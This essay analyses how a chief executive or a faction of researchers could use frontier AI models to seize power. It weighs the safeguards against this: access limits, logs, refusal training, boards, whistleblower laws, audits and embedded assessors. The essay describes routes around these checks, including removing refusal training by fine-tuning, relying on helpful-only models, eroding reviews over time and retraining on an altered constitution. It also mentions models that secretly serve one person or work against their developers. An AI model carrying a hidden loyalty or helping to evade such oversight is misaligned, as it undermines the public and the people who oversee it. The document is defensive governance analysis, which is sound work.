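Whether the cut makes the company safer depends on how likely the chief executive is to attempt a takeover. Suppose that chance is 1%, and that 10% of unstopped executive attempts would succeed but only 1% of unstopped staff attempts. The cut then raises the overall chance of a takeover from about 0.02% to 0.09%. It would make the company safer only if the chance of his trying were below about 0.2%. Real witnesses are not independent, and most people who use a model never see what the chief executive does with it, so the benefit of wide access is probably smaller than calculated here, though the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

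A company can resolve part of the conflict by separating permission to change a model from permission to use it. Very few people need to copy or alter the weights, so many more can be limited to using the finished model through a system that logs their requests. Forethought recommends sharing AI research capabilities with employees and auditors so that nobody can create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect. It recommends sharing strategic advice even more widely, including with all political parties. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who defend critical systems, while several groups monitor their use.

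Companies can also tell employees about a model's risks without giving them access to the model. Anthropic says it will give its full, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Reading a report would not enable them to misuse the model, but they might notice if it left out something they had worked on.

Forethought's answer to the conflict is that security has to hold against the most senior people as well as the most junior. It recommends keeping different human teams in charge of different stages of model development, even after AI can do all the work. Several people would review all the code used in development. Helpful-only models would be available only through systems that log their use or require several people's permission, and companies might avoid making such models at all. A red team would try to obtain an unrestricted model and plant a loyalty under realistic conditions.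 The company would learn much more about how well the safeguards bind executives if one member of the red team played the chief executive and gave orders.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader, such as a chief executive, could remove many of these safeguards, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. If a safeguard is written into a contract between a company and a government, neither can change it alone. Removing shared decision-making would weaken other powerful people, who might resist. A leader can also complain that a safeguard slows the company down, so safeguards that take little of researchers' time are harder to abolish. And if most plotters would be opportunists, obstacles could prevent most attempts.

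These safeguards work best against a chief executive who is tempted to seize power but has no plan. He would first have to abolish a rule, and the people who lost out would ask why. They work less well against someone who weakens the rules gradually, especially if he has honest reasons at the time. An executive might drop a review in 2026 to meet a release date, then find two years later that its absence would help him seize power, when staff would remember the original decision as ordinary business.

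Forethought also hopes that leaders will accept strong limits now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. This seems reasonable while several companies are closely matched, but a chief executive whose company had pulled well ahead would find the argument less persuasive.

### Models that refuse

Another safeguard is for the AI itself to refuse the insider's request. Anthropic's constitution, a public document on how its Claude models should think and behave, says that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and the constitution says Claude should think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude is meant to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, can still be held to account by courts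 or elections, and is acting openly. The constitution also lists a handful of things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions, and one of them is helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, takes a different approach by committing OpenAI not to let people use them for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. These commitments read as promises about what the company will permit. The Spec also ranks instructions by authority, and OpenAI sets the highest rules, which neither customers nor users can override. This protects the public from a customer who wants help with a coup, but it may not protect them from a chief executive who could rewrite those rules.

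A model that reliably refused to help seize power would hinder both the chief executive and a small faction of researchers. It might hinder the chief executive more, because he would have to go back to asking employees for technical help. Reliable refusal is also the only internal safeguard that does not depend on an employee standing up to the boss.

But the model has to recognise that it is being asked to help with a coup. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup closely resemble legal activities such as lobbying, and that finding weaknesses in a computer system is the first step in both fixing and exploiting them. The pattern might be visible only across many conversations, so Forethought wants companies to review records of use afterwards, together with the user's role. Questions about army procurement would look more suspicious from a researcher than from a chief executive, who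 might be preparing for a sales meeting.

A chief executive whom Claude refused to help could try a different model, and the board might never hear about it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude must for now rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because the company does not yet trust Claude's judgement about when to do so. Forethought recommends that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic could do this without changing its general rule by giving Claude an approved channel to the board, though false alarms would be a nuisance and management would probably set up the channel.

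Helpful-only models are the largest gap in these safeguards. The constitution covers Claude models for general use, and Anthropic says some specialised models do not fully fit it. A helpful-only model has no refusal training, so it would help a chief executive or a faction. Many researchers could also fine-tune a model that refuses until it complied, which favours a faction over a chief executive who has no technical help.

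A chief executive could instead change the constitution and train the next model on the new version. Publication makes this riskier, since employees, customers and journalists can compare the versions. If he left the published version alone but trained the model on something else, Anthropic's planned search for training data that conflicts with the constitution might expose it. As with the logs, that would depend largely on who read the results.

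### Boards and the people who could warn them

A board that can dismiss the chief executive is in theory the strongest check on him, but its power depends on who elects the directors and what they know. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its board could not remove him against his will for long. Google DeepMind's chief executive has superiors at Alphabet, its parent company, but Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman and did so in 2023, but he returned within days.

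At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors, which would make it harder for the chief executive to fill the board with allies. He has more freedom in day-to-day decisions about risk. Under the company's policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model, and they tell the board and the Trust afterwards. They need advance approval from both bodies only if the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much the same danger anyway.

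Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. It must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. A chief executive who wanted a friendly reviewer would have to persuade trustees he did not appoint.

Boards still rely on someone to tell them what is happening. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises not to retaliate and gives the board a quarterly summary. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the people who receive it must be a director. The policy does not guarantee this for reports about the chief executive, where it would matter more. Anthropic also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

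California is one of the few places with a whistleblower law written for AI companies. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. This exception allows for the possibility of wrongdoing by senior executives, which company rules seldom do.

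SB 53's whistleblower protections have two gaps. They may not cover an engineer who prepares training data, since that job may not count as managing safety risks. They also may not cover a secret plan to make a model loyal to one person, because the law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage from dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. California's older whistleblower law would help fill both gaps because it protects employees in general who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime. But an employee who found only an odd training run might not be sure it was a crime.

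American federal law protects whistleblowers only on particular subjects, such as securities fraud, and has no equivalent of SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to provide one. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It could help staff in a company's European offices, but most people who train frontier models work in the United States.

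Whistleblower laws are more useful against a chief executive than against a faction, because an employee who reports the head of her company may have no other protection. But they offer compensation only after she has lost her job, and they don't guarantee that anyone will believe her.

### Auditors and embedded assessors

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require outside audits of large AI developers from January 2028. Transformer explains that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan but not whether the plan is any good. If the plan bans everyone from having unlogged access to a model, the auditors could catch a chief executive who had it. But a company could pass the audit despite its chief executive having that access if its plan says nothing about executives. Anthropic's own policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which also covers procedure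 and not results.

California's requirements for models used inside companies are also mild. The largest developers must send their assessments of the risks from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and a single adviser there reviews them. The law sets no minimum standard for the reports' contents. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but legislators dropped this requirement after companies objected. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will let the state's Department of Financial Services issue more detailed rules.

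Embedded assessors, the newest outside check, work inside a company for weeks or months with access to some of its systems. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to accept them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of finished models.

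Apollo's work is the most relevant to secret loyalties. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that the company could detect such behaviour. The team will see selected training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. A planted loyalty would be most likely to leave traces there, whoever planted it. But Apollo is looking for models that defy the company, so its tests might not cover a model that secretly served the head of the company.

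The terms would help more with a faction than with a chief executive. OpenAI has approved a list of employees with whom Apollo may talk. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee who suspected the chief executive would probably mind this, while one who suspected a colleague might not. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

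OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Apollo has also kept some independence. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, though readers would not know the reason.

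OpenAI connects the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reported to a committee of independent directors could be a useful check on a chief executive, because the findings would not have to pass through him. But the accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it relies on the chief executives who signed it to keep their promise. It also gives the president influence over the companies, and a head of state could plot to seize power too.

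In December 2026, SB 53 is the main American law in force that specifically covers insiders' warnings and companies' internal use of frontier models. New York's law takes effect in weeks, and Illinois's audits won't begin for more than a year. Nearly everything else that might restrain a chief executive depends on company policy, a voluntary agreement or the board.

| Safeguard | Against a researcher faction | Against a chief executive | Position in December 2026 |
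|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Strong if enforced across teams | Weak, since he can ask for access or change the rules; may give him exclusive access | Company policy, with large differences between companies |
| Multi-party authorisation | Strong unless members approve one another's requests | Weak while the approvers work for him | OpenAI lists it for unreleased weights; Anthropic announced plans for it in 2024 |
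| Central, tamper-proof logs | Strong if somebody reads them | Useful only if he cannot exempt himself unseen | Anthropic is working towards comprehensive logs |
| Monitoring of AI use | Fairly strong, especially against unregistered jobs | Weak against projects he has approved | Much expanded at OpenAI since July 2026 |
| Models that refuse | Moderate; members may be able to retrain the model | Moderate; he loses technical help unless he obtains a helpful-only model | Explicit in Anthropic's constitution, less direct in OpenAI's Model Spec |
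| Board that can dismiss | Rarely needed | Strong on paper, weak if he controls the votes or the staff back him | Varies by company |
| Whistleblower protection | Helpful, though colleagues can usually go to a manager | Among the most useful, because it does not need his consent | In force in California and, for breaches of the AI Act, in the EU; no federal equivalent |
| Audits of a company's own plan | Moderate | Weak unless the plan covers executives | Illinois requires them from January 2028 |
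| Embedded assessors | Moderate | Limited, because the company negotiates the terms | Voluntary; OpenAI has agreements with four organisations |
| White House accord | Little direct effect | Potentially useful if the auditor reports to independent directors | Signed, voluntary and unenforceable |
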